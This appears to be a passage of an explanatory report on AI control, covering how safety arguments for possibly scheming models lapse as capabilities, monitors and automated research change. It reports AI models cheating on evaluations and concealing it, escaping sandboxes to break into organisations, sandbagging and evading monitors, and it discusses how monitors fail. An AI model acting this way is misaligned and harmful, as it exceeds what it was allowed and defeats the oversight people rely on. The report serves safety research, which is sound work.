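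Greenblatt and Shlegeris allowed for errors of this kind. They thought that if a company estimated from its tests that the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model was below 1%, the real chance was probably more like 5% to 20%. If there is a 15% chance that the model is scheming, the overall risk is 0.75% to 3%, which is high for a catastrophe.

### Monitors that catch enough

The skill gap has the most effect on how long the argument stays valid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of serious attempts and the company's safety argument requires at least 80%. By the Elo formula, the model can gain about 140 points on the monitor before the argument fails. If it gains 10 points a month, the argument stays valid for about 14 months. But in UK AISI's sandbox test, Claude Mythos 5.2 was at least 266 points ahead of earlier models. One jump of that size would cut detection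 from 90% to 66%, and the argument would fail as soon as the company started using the new model.

Monitors can also lose evidence when models write down little of their reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models in UK AISI's cheating tests wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. Others considered in writing whether the action was cheating, then went ahead. The institute relies on both people and an AI monitor to find such cases.

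### People who respond in time

A monitor's alert is useful only if noticing and stopping a problem takes less time than the model needs to do serious harm. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. If the model does something harmful one hour into a four-hour session, the review may come three and a half hours later, which is longer than the 45 minutes Knight Capital's faulty software took to do its damage.

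As models get faster, they need less time to do harm, while people still read at the same speed. People also take longer to understand an alert when the work is more advanced, so a wider capability gap gives them less time to respond when they need more. After the incidents of summer 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for real-time oversight and plans for responding to the unexpected. In its statement, the NCSC warned that detection after the fact will not be enough.

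### A setting that stays the same

A safety case describes what the model can access, which tools it has, what it remembers and how it reasons. Any of these can change while the capability gap stays the same. For example, a company that switched to a model with hidden reasoning would need a new safety case, even if the new model was no more capable than the old one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, other things being equal, prefer designs in which a model has to write down long reasoning, at least until people can learn as much from its internal workings.

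### Failures that nobody notices

A company sometimes finds out at once that a premise is false, but each premise can also fail without setting off an alert. In one of UK AISI's cheating tests, a mistake in the set-up made the test impossible. The model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems through an outside service and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and the institute strengthened its defences.

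| Premise | How it might fail visibly | How it might fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can match the model | The model does something in use that no tester had managed | Testers find no attack because the model is better at this than they are |
| Monitors catch enough | An audit finds harm that the monitor let through | Alerts become rarer because the monitor understands less of the work |
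| People respond in time | Staff stop an attack too late | No attack has yet been fast enough to test the response |
| The setting stays as described | Staff see a supposedly isolated model using the internet | A team adds a tool or a memory and nobody updates the safety case |

Unnoticed failures are worse because the company keeps relying on the safety argument. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and only that accident prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases of its own. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. The earliest case dated from April, so anyone who assumed those environments were isolated had been wrong for about three months.

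Regular retesting limits how long a company relies on a safety argument that has failed. If the company retests every three months and the tests always reveal a failure, it will rely on the failed argument for a month and a half on average. If each round of tests has only a 50% chance of revealing the failure, the average rises to four and a half months. A model that sandbags would lengthen that period further.

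A long delay can also make recovery harder. Companies need AI help to oversee AI, and they get honest help only while they can still catch models that don't cooperate. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* argues that a company that falls behind can lose the tools it relied on to keep up. However, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), AI systems leave far more extensive records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which staff would not accept. With good records, a company can at least discover an old failure once it knows what to look for.

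### UK AISI's study of how oversight could fail

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) is the broadest attempt to list what could go wrong. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

The team rated each problem for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the problem becomes as severe as its rating indicates before AI research is fully automated. It is rated on a scale from British intelligence analysis, on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. Severity measures the damage to one channel of oversight, such as reading a model's reasoning, and has four levels from low to extremely high. An extremely high rating means the problem would substantially compromise that channel and leave no clear fallback. The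 ratings are the team's own judgements and don't cover models far beyond human ability.

The problems that rated highest fall into six areas.

| What overseers rely on | How well it works now | The concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative evidence a monitor has | Already under significant pressure |
| Actions alone | Adequate where a harmful action is obviously incriminating | Not enough without other evidence |
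| Tests before release | Central to audits | Models that recognise tests are starting to undermine some audits |
| Memory and learning | Models store memories and exchange messages as text | Future models may use unreadable memories or keep learning between sessions |
| Internal workings | Companies use simple detectors for some purposes | Advanced methods are not ready to replace what other channels lose |
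| Training models to be honest | Mostly at an early stage | The honesty may not carry over to real use |

Taylor and colleagues were unsure about any single item but thought that oversight as a whole would probably get worse unless somebody intervened. This is reasonable. If twenty independent problems each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 88%. Real problems share causes, which may make that chance lower but makes several problems more likely to happen together.

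The experts' most important disagreement for a control-based argument was whether monitoring a model's actions, with safeguards that can block or undo them, is enough to prevent harm. If it is, the argument could remain valid even if models' reasoning becomes unreadable; otherwise, companies need stronger evidence that a model is aligned before they use it. UK AISI's December results partly support both sides, because a monitor that saw only actions missed many escapes from the weakest sandbox but caught nearly all of the most complex escapes.

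The experts also disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence. They disagreed about whether a model's behaviour in staged temptations is good evidence of how it behaves in real use, and whether a model trained to be open with its overseers stays open outside training. When presenting the study, Taylor listed another disagreement, about how far models will think in concepts that people don't have.

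UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes existing methods as largely effective on current models and does not predict that monitoring is about to stop working. Taylor and colleagues think that companies could have prevented some past failures by using methods they already had. But few people routinely measure the properties these methods depend on, so some loss of effectiveness could go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that companies state which properties each safety claim relies on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". They also recommend keeping some sources of evidence out of training. For example, if a company trains a model until its reasoning looks harmless, harmless-looking reasoning is then only weak evidence that the model is safe.

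### Which models control can handle

Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that companies could control early "transformatively useful" AI without a fundamental research breakthrough. They meant AI that could substantially reduce the risk from later systems, probably by making research and development perhaps 30 times faster. They expected such models to be very dangerous without safeguards, because research requires much the same skills, such as planning and programming, as escaping and gaining power. But they expected companies to build these models before building any too capable to control.

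Their reason was that a schemer facing a careful company wouldn't know which situations were real, would have little chance to practise, and could be exposed by one mistake. They conceded that this optimism came mostly from thinking through many cases. They also assumed that early useful models would not be wildly superhuman at a few dangerous skills, such as hacking and persuasion. The break-ins of 2026 make that assumption look weaker for hacking, but they are well short of what Greenblatt and Shlegeris meant by wildly superhuman. They meant work that a team of people couldn't do, or couldn't understand, in months.

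They were clear that control would fail for much stronger systems. People and trusted models have limited abilities, and once the gap between them and the strongest model is too large, safeguards become unaffordable or nobody can tell whether they work. The length of the useful period therefore depends on the trust ceiling. If G is the largest gap that the safeguards can handle, a company can control the frontier model only while

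F(t) ≤ T(t) + G.

In the earlier example, where the frontier gains 10 points a month and trusted models stop at 130, control fails after month 18 if G is 150 points. If the trusted ceiling instead rises by 5 points a month from month 9, control lasts until month 27. Greenblatt and Shlegeris relied on their confidence that GPT-4 wasn't scheming, and wrote that they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against people.

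They also worried that the useful period could be too short, perhaps six months or a year, if companies developed AI as fast as possible. In another of their examples, setting up the safeguards takes three months, and making all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years of ordinary research. At 30 times the normal speed, that research takes a year, so the company needs fifteen months in total. A useful period of one year would leave nine months for research, enough for 22.5 of the 30 years. A model that sped up research 3,000 times would finish in days, but the company would still need three months to set up the safeguards. Making the research 100 times faster would therefore shorten the total time by a factor of only about five, and the faster model would probably be much harder to control.

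Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped that the leading companies would delay building uncontrollable models for several years. They expected those companies to have time to delay because they would be one to three years ahead of others who might pose a large risk. But in July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter stating that competition discourages any one company from slowing down and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, whose text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

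#### Strategies that people can't foresee

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith identifies superhuman strategies as the central difficulty. A model might find a way to gain power that people couldn't have thought of beforehand, so testers couldn't have tried it. It might also find one that people couldn't recognise as it happened, so a human reviewer would approve it even if a monitor flagged it. Gardner-Challis, Bostock and colleagues, whose work on safety cases also relies on testers, admit that once models exceed human experts, "we don't know how to bound risk".

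Carlsmith treats shortages of time and attention as real but less fundamental. Suppose a company checks a random 10% of a model's actions. If serious harm takes 50 actions, the chance that the company checks none of them is about 0.5%. If it takes only five, the chance is 59%. More computing power can help by making checks faster and more complete, but not if the checker can't recognise harmful actions.

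Carlsmith thinks people would need superhuman help to oversee superintelligent models, and that they might build up to it using weaker models they trust. Relying on untrusted models for this seems "extremely dicey" to him, because models that can find superhuman ways to cause harm may also find superhuman ways to collude. He therefore considers control most promising for earlier systems and expects people will need a mature science of AI motivation by the time they build superintelligence. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hold a similar view. Carlsmith adds that a model's abilities will probably be uneven, so even one that is roughly human-level overall might have a few strategies people can't detect. If so, control could stop being useful earlier than the model's general capability suggests.

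#### Whether the early period matters most

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth disputes the value of the whole approach. He argues that most of the danger comes from later, stronger AI, and that controlling early systems doesn't remove it. In the typical disaster he imagines, a company asks an early model that isn't scheming how to align a superintelligence, and gets a plausible but wrong answer. The company can't safely test the answer, its researchers find it convincing, and they go ahead. Even a perfect control-based argument for the early model wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only what the model might do deliberately.

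Shlegeris replied that these limitations are real but don't justify giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. If early schemers can't escape or sabotage research, people have more time and can get more useful work out of them. An escaped schemer might also push developers into building something uncontrollable they would otherwise have avoided. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, but accepts that control isn't a complete plan.

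A commenter objected that companies would use the extra work to build superintelligence faster, so safety research might not catch up. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, though he said that doesn't make it wrong. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't settled it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

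The incidents of 2026 give Wentworth some support, because the models involved mostly seemed to be pursuing their tasks rather than scheming. METR's credulous AI reviewer also shows how a model can mislead people without intending to. But better monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face agents whatever their motives, so safeguards designed for schemers can be worth having even if schemers are rare. These safeguards don't show whether a model's safety research is correct, so a company that relies on that research needs separate evidence that it is.

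### What could replace the argument

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four kinds of safety case, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to make. A company can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that another AI whose judgement people trust has found it safe. When one kind of argument no longer holds, the company has to use a harder one.

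A company might restore a failing control argument by relying more on the model's written reasoning. Schulz proposes arguing that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any written reasoning that made a catastrophe possible. The text doesn't have to reflect everything the model thinks, as long as the model can't work out the dangerous parts without writing them down. Testers therefore have to measure the most each new model can do without written reasoning. The argument may not stay valid for long, because GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that take a person 40 minutes. If a dangerous plan takes a skilled person a working day to devise, and planning improves as mathematics has, two more jumps as large as Astra's would be enough for a model to devise the plan without writing down its reasoning.

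To argue that a model is trustworthy, the company needs evidence about its inclinations, such as audits that find no harmful goals and methods that can identify goals from its internal workings. Monitoring can also contribute, and Schulz points out that it then has to work only during testing, where people can read more of the reasoning themselves and control what the model has learned about evading monitors. But the new evidence must not depend on whatever has just failed. If control failed because the model's reasoning became unreadable, an audit that relied on reading that reasoning fails too.

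A company that relies on another AI's judgement needs evidence that the judge is honest and competent. It can't simply check the verdict, because it uses the judge only when it can't reach a verdict itself. It could test the judge on models with known hidden faults, but this would have the same limits as the tests researchers already run on auditors.

None of these replacements is ready for much stronger models. UK AISI wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for such models, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times). Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes, partly because models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes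 learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they have to.

If a company's safety argument lapses before a replacement is ready, the company can still go back to an older model or give the new one fewer tools and less access. Either choice reduces the useful work it gets from the models, so it has reason to prepare the replacement argument early. In the example where control fails after month 18, a company that needs a year to gather the new evidence has to start by month 6, three months before the gap begins to widen.

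## How automated AI research changes the timetable

A company that gives itself a year to prepare its next safety argument assumes that research will continue at roughly its present pace. AI now does a good part of that research, which could make a year too short or more than enough. AI labour speeds up frontier development, so the untrusted model improves sooner. It can also speed up work on monitors and on the evidence that would let the company trust a stronger model.

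Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control-based argument holds only while the capability gap is at most 100 points. The gap is now 60, the trusted model is stuck at its trust ceiling, and the frontier gains 10 points a month, so the argument holds for four months. If AI labour doubles the frontier's pace without helping trust research, the argument holds for two months.

Speeding up both kinds of research equally doesn't recover the lost time. If the frontier instead gains 15 points a month and the trusted model gains 5, the gap again grows by 10 points a month.

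| What AI labour speeds up | Frontier, points a month | Trusted model, points a month | Time until the gap reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 5 | 4 months |
| Frontier research twofold | 30 | 5 | 1.6 months |
| Both twofold | 30 | 10 | 2 months |
| Frontier research twofold, trust research fourfold | 30 | 20 | 4 months |

When all AI development moves twice as fast, the argument fails in half the time. This matters more because people cannot also respond twice as fast.

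### How much of the research AI does now

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" here means level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records.

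OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated the share of researchers' tasks that the company's agents complete unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

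OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day they worked themselves. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

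Agents are weaker at research judgement. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers said agents still lack taste in research and produce "AI slop", which people have to review closely before scaling it up. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. This is an especially bad sign for trust research, because a company that uses models to test other models needs accurate reports of what they found.

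This weakness seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, but that they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the coding agent Codex. At Anthropic, Claude's choice of what to try next at difficult points in real projects matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

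### From faster work to faster progress

None of these figures directly shows how much sooner the next model arrives. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview mentioned a fourfold gain in productivity. Greenblatt replied in April 2026 with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which examines what such a number would mean. He proposed measuring serial labour acceleration, which is how many times as fast all of a company's staff would have to work for the company to do equally well without AI. His low-confidence guess for Anthropic was about 1.55.

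Faster staff don't speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and part of AI progress comes simply from larger training runs. With Greenblatt's preferred constants,

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × s^0.55 + ⅓.

The first term covers better methods, which he thinks account for about two thirds of progress, and the second covers the growth of training runs. The table applies the formula to the company whose trusted model is stuck, using its 10 points a month as the pace without AI.

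| Labour acceleration | Speed of AI progress | How long the argument lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 months |
| 1.55 | 1.18 | 3.4 months |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.3 months |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 months |

Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold labour acceleration would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic believed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders can't check this well. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

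Measurements of model capabilities don't yet show that automation has doubled the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But it dates the change to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models and long before AI led much research. More recently, a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), said that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, which is close to what Greenblatt's formula gives for his estimate of 1.55, though the two series may differ for reasons other than automation.

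Recent trends already reflect any speed-up from AI assistance so far. A forecaster who extends METR's doubling times should therefore shorten them only for further automation, to avoid counting the existing speed-up twice.

### Whether trust research speeds up as much

AI labour helps most where it gets quick, reliable feedback. A model trying to make training cheaper can run a small experiment and measure the savings. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour. An automated researcher rewarded for lowering the rate of detected misbehaviour might succeed by making the misbehaviour harder to detect.

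Work on monitors falls in between. Researchers can plant known flaws in code and count how many a monitor catches, so AI can quickly improve monitors against those flaws. They can't score a monitor on flaws nobody has thought of. Automation therefore seems likely to improve monitors faster than it raises the trust ceiling. In the example, a company could then tolerate a larger gap, but the gap would grow just as fast.

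Auditors also need realistic environments for good tests, and agents are still bad at building them. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's agents answered 72% of technical questions successfully but managed to create environments for training and evaluating models only 29% of the time.

Companies can compensate by assigning more labour to safety. At OpenAI, documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. At Anthropic, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for all AI research, but about 12% of that used for research carried out by AI itself. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* notes that these shares are conservative, because Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it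 served safety and capabilities equally.

A company can also slow frontier development. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra further, and the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers put computing power equal to about 85% of that decline into training other models. If those models are weaker, the restriction still narrows the capability gap for a time, but the freed computing power doesn't automatically go to trust research.

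OpenAI writes that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. On the same day, its chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

The capability gap covers only part of what automation does to oversight. A company might have an excellent monitor and nobody free to act on its alerts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written work for errors. It then defines

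oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

A company may do less oversight than it could, because managers may decide that a check costs too much or takes too long.

Automation can shrink the gap by helping researchers build better tools for checking work and by freeing them from routine tasks, if they spend the saved time on checking. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes. But agents write more code and make more decisions than people did, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. A company that employs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from building their systems, which they need to spot errors.

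Anthropic's figures show that people already review very few of its AI agents' transcripts. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and a monitor checked every action before it was taken. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it made that month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures describe the oversight that took place but don't show how much was needed, because they can't include anything both systems missed.

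*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests estimating that part by rechecking past work for errors that escaped review. It also suggests tracking how often AI contributes to high-stakes decisions and how researchers divide their time. A rise in both escaped errors and high-stakes use would be a stronger warning than a rise in either alone.

### A model of the race

EleutherAI published a mathematical model in 2026 that describes both effects of AI labour in one set of equations. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Labour is uncooperative if a more mature audit would later flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more such misbehaviour in later AI models. All other labour is cooperative. EleutherAI classifies labour task by task, so a single AI model can do both kinds.

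Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u the cooperative share, and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Uncooperative work comes from two sources. Cooperative AI and people produce some by accident, at a rate k that EleutherAI calls leakage. Existing uncooperative work also reproduces itself at a rate r. Before any correction, the total is

G = k(c + h) + r·u.

(The full model allows separate leakage rates for people and AI, but its central estimate for both is 0.062. The central value of r is 1, which means uncooperative work reproduces as well as cooperative work does.) If developers have fixed a share f of the problems, the uncooperative work that gets through is (1 − f)G. The total amount of new work is

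F = c + h + r·u − δ·f·G,

where δ is the share of corrected work that developers throw away instead of putting to good use, with a central value of 0.7. The uncooperative pool then moves towards its share of new work:

u′ = γ[(1 − f)G/F − u].

The dash means change per unit of growth in automation, not per month. One unit is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The parameter γ, about 1.75, sets how quickly new work replaces old.

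The share f comes from a contest between detection and new kinds of failure. Let b be the stock of problems that developers have documented but not fixed, s the stock they have fixed, and e the stock of ways to fail or hide that their checks don't cover. Then

- share of misbehaviour they can observe = (b + s)/(b + s + e)
- share they have fixed, f = s/(b + s + e)

Cooperative AI and people add to b, and developers move problems from b to s at a steady rate. Automation adds new kinds of failure to the stock e even when no AI is trying to hide, because an automated research organisation is harder to inspect than an assistant doing small tasks. Uncooperative labour also adds deliberate methods of evasion to e, twice as fast as the same amount of cooperative labour improves detection.

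#### Why the uncooperative share rises

Putting the central values into these equations shows what happens as human labour becomes a smaller part of the total.

| Situation | Problems fixed | Uncooperative share of AI labour | Uncooperative share of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with five times as much human labour as AI labour | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| The same without human labour | 28% | 5% | 8% |
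| Long run | 19% | 25% | 25% |

At first, new work is no worse than existing AI work, so the uncooperative share stays level. Human labour produces some uncooperative AI by accident, but it also dilutes the uncooperative work that copies itself. Once AI labour far exceeds human labour, that dilution disappears. The uncooperative share then rises, and evasion with it, until the share settles near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk.

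If AI labour doubles every five months, it matches human labour about a year after the starting point. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that and takes more than five years to pass 20%. EleutherAI also ran the model many times, varying the uncertain quantities. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed that level about 1.4 years after AI labour matched human labour, and the fastest quarter did so within about five months. In 35% of all runs, the share settled below 10%.

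In the model, control either holds or weakens gradually, with no sudden change when AI labour overtakes human labour, so there is no single handover after which a company could stop preparing. The speed of automation cancels out of the equations, so a faster takeoff goes through the same stages in less time, as in the example where both kinds of research doubled.

#### What drives the result

The model doesn't include separate trusted and untrusted AIs or a capability gap between them, so it can't show how long a particular monitor remains adequate. The closest related idea is a suggestion that companies use older, better-proven AI models for AI development specifically, which would reduce risk but slow research.

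The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all the misbehaviour developers see today can reproduce itself. EleutherAI says this isn't true now but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of the misbehaviour could reproduce itself, the uncooperative share would settle around 1.5%. Halving the leakage rate would also bring the share below 10%, while slightly more pessimistic values lead to complete takeover. The estimate that developers can observe half of all misbehaviour rests on indirect evidence, and the model keeps leakage constant however capable AI becomes. EleutherAI's assumption that AI had sped up developers by about 20% looks sounder, since Greenblatt's constants imply about 27% for research alone.

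Because there is so much uncertainty, the model is more useful for comparing responses than for predicting a date. On the central path, about three times as much monitoring effort keeps the uncooperative share below 10%. Developers would have to fix known problems six times as fast to achieve the same result. Even extremely fast fixing can't get the share much below 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed.

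In the model, observed misbehaviour may also serve as a warning sign. If it is no higher than today when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But a low rate of observed misbehaviour can't establish that control is holding, because every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same.

### Five years of progress in one

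Ryan Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. In a 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*), his median expectation was that the year after full automation would bring four or five years of AI progress at the current pace. Because computing power can't grow that quickly, he thinks five years of progress in one year would require roughly eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

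He reasons that developers can train models on many small research tasks with measurable results, such as making a small training run faster. Partial success is visible, and separate improvements usually add up. He expects the skills to carry over to larger projects, though less well. He thinks the hardest part to automate is deciding how to run very large experiments, because a company can run only a few.

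The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had expected computing power and data from human experts to limit AI progress. He pointed out that AI companies pay a great deal for such data, and Greenblatt replied that they spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power. Patel answered that oil is also a small share of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He also doubted that training on small tasks would teach a model to find new ways of thinking about a problem, and he expected the easy discoveries to be gone by 2030. He still concluded that Greenblatt had made a good case that such a speed-up was plausible.

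Barak expects more gradual progress, continuing steadily along METR's trend. One of three futures that Anthropic has described is also more gradual, with AI continuing to make research more efficient while people still direct it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path, and that human code review has already become its new bottleneck. Such bottlenecks limit the total speed-up. If human review takes up 10% of the original research time and AI makes everything else instant, research can go at most ten times faster. A company also has a reason to cut review that slows it down, which would remove one limit on the pace.

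Some of OpenAI's researchers see poor research judgement in current agents, which favours the gradual view for now. This is weaker evidence about 2030, because agents' success on assigned tasks rose quickly during 2026. Greenblatt also places the jump he describes about four years away.

If the jump comes, the frontier in the opening example would gain 40 to 50 points a month, and an argument with a 40-point margin would hold for a month or less. A trusted model six months behind the frontier would lag by an amount of progress that takes two years or more at today's pace. Trust research would have to speed up just as sharply, and the models whose trustworthiness is in question would do much of it. Evidence that people gather before the jump would not depend on those models.
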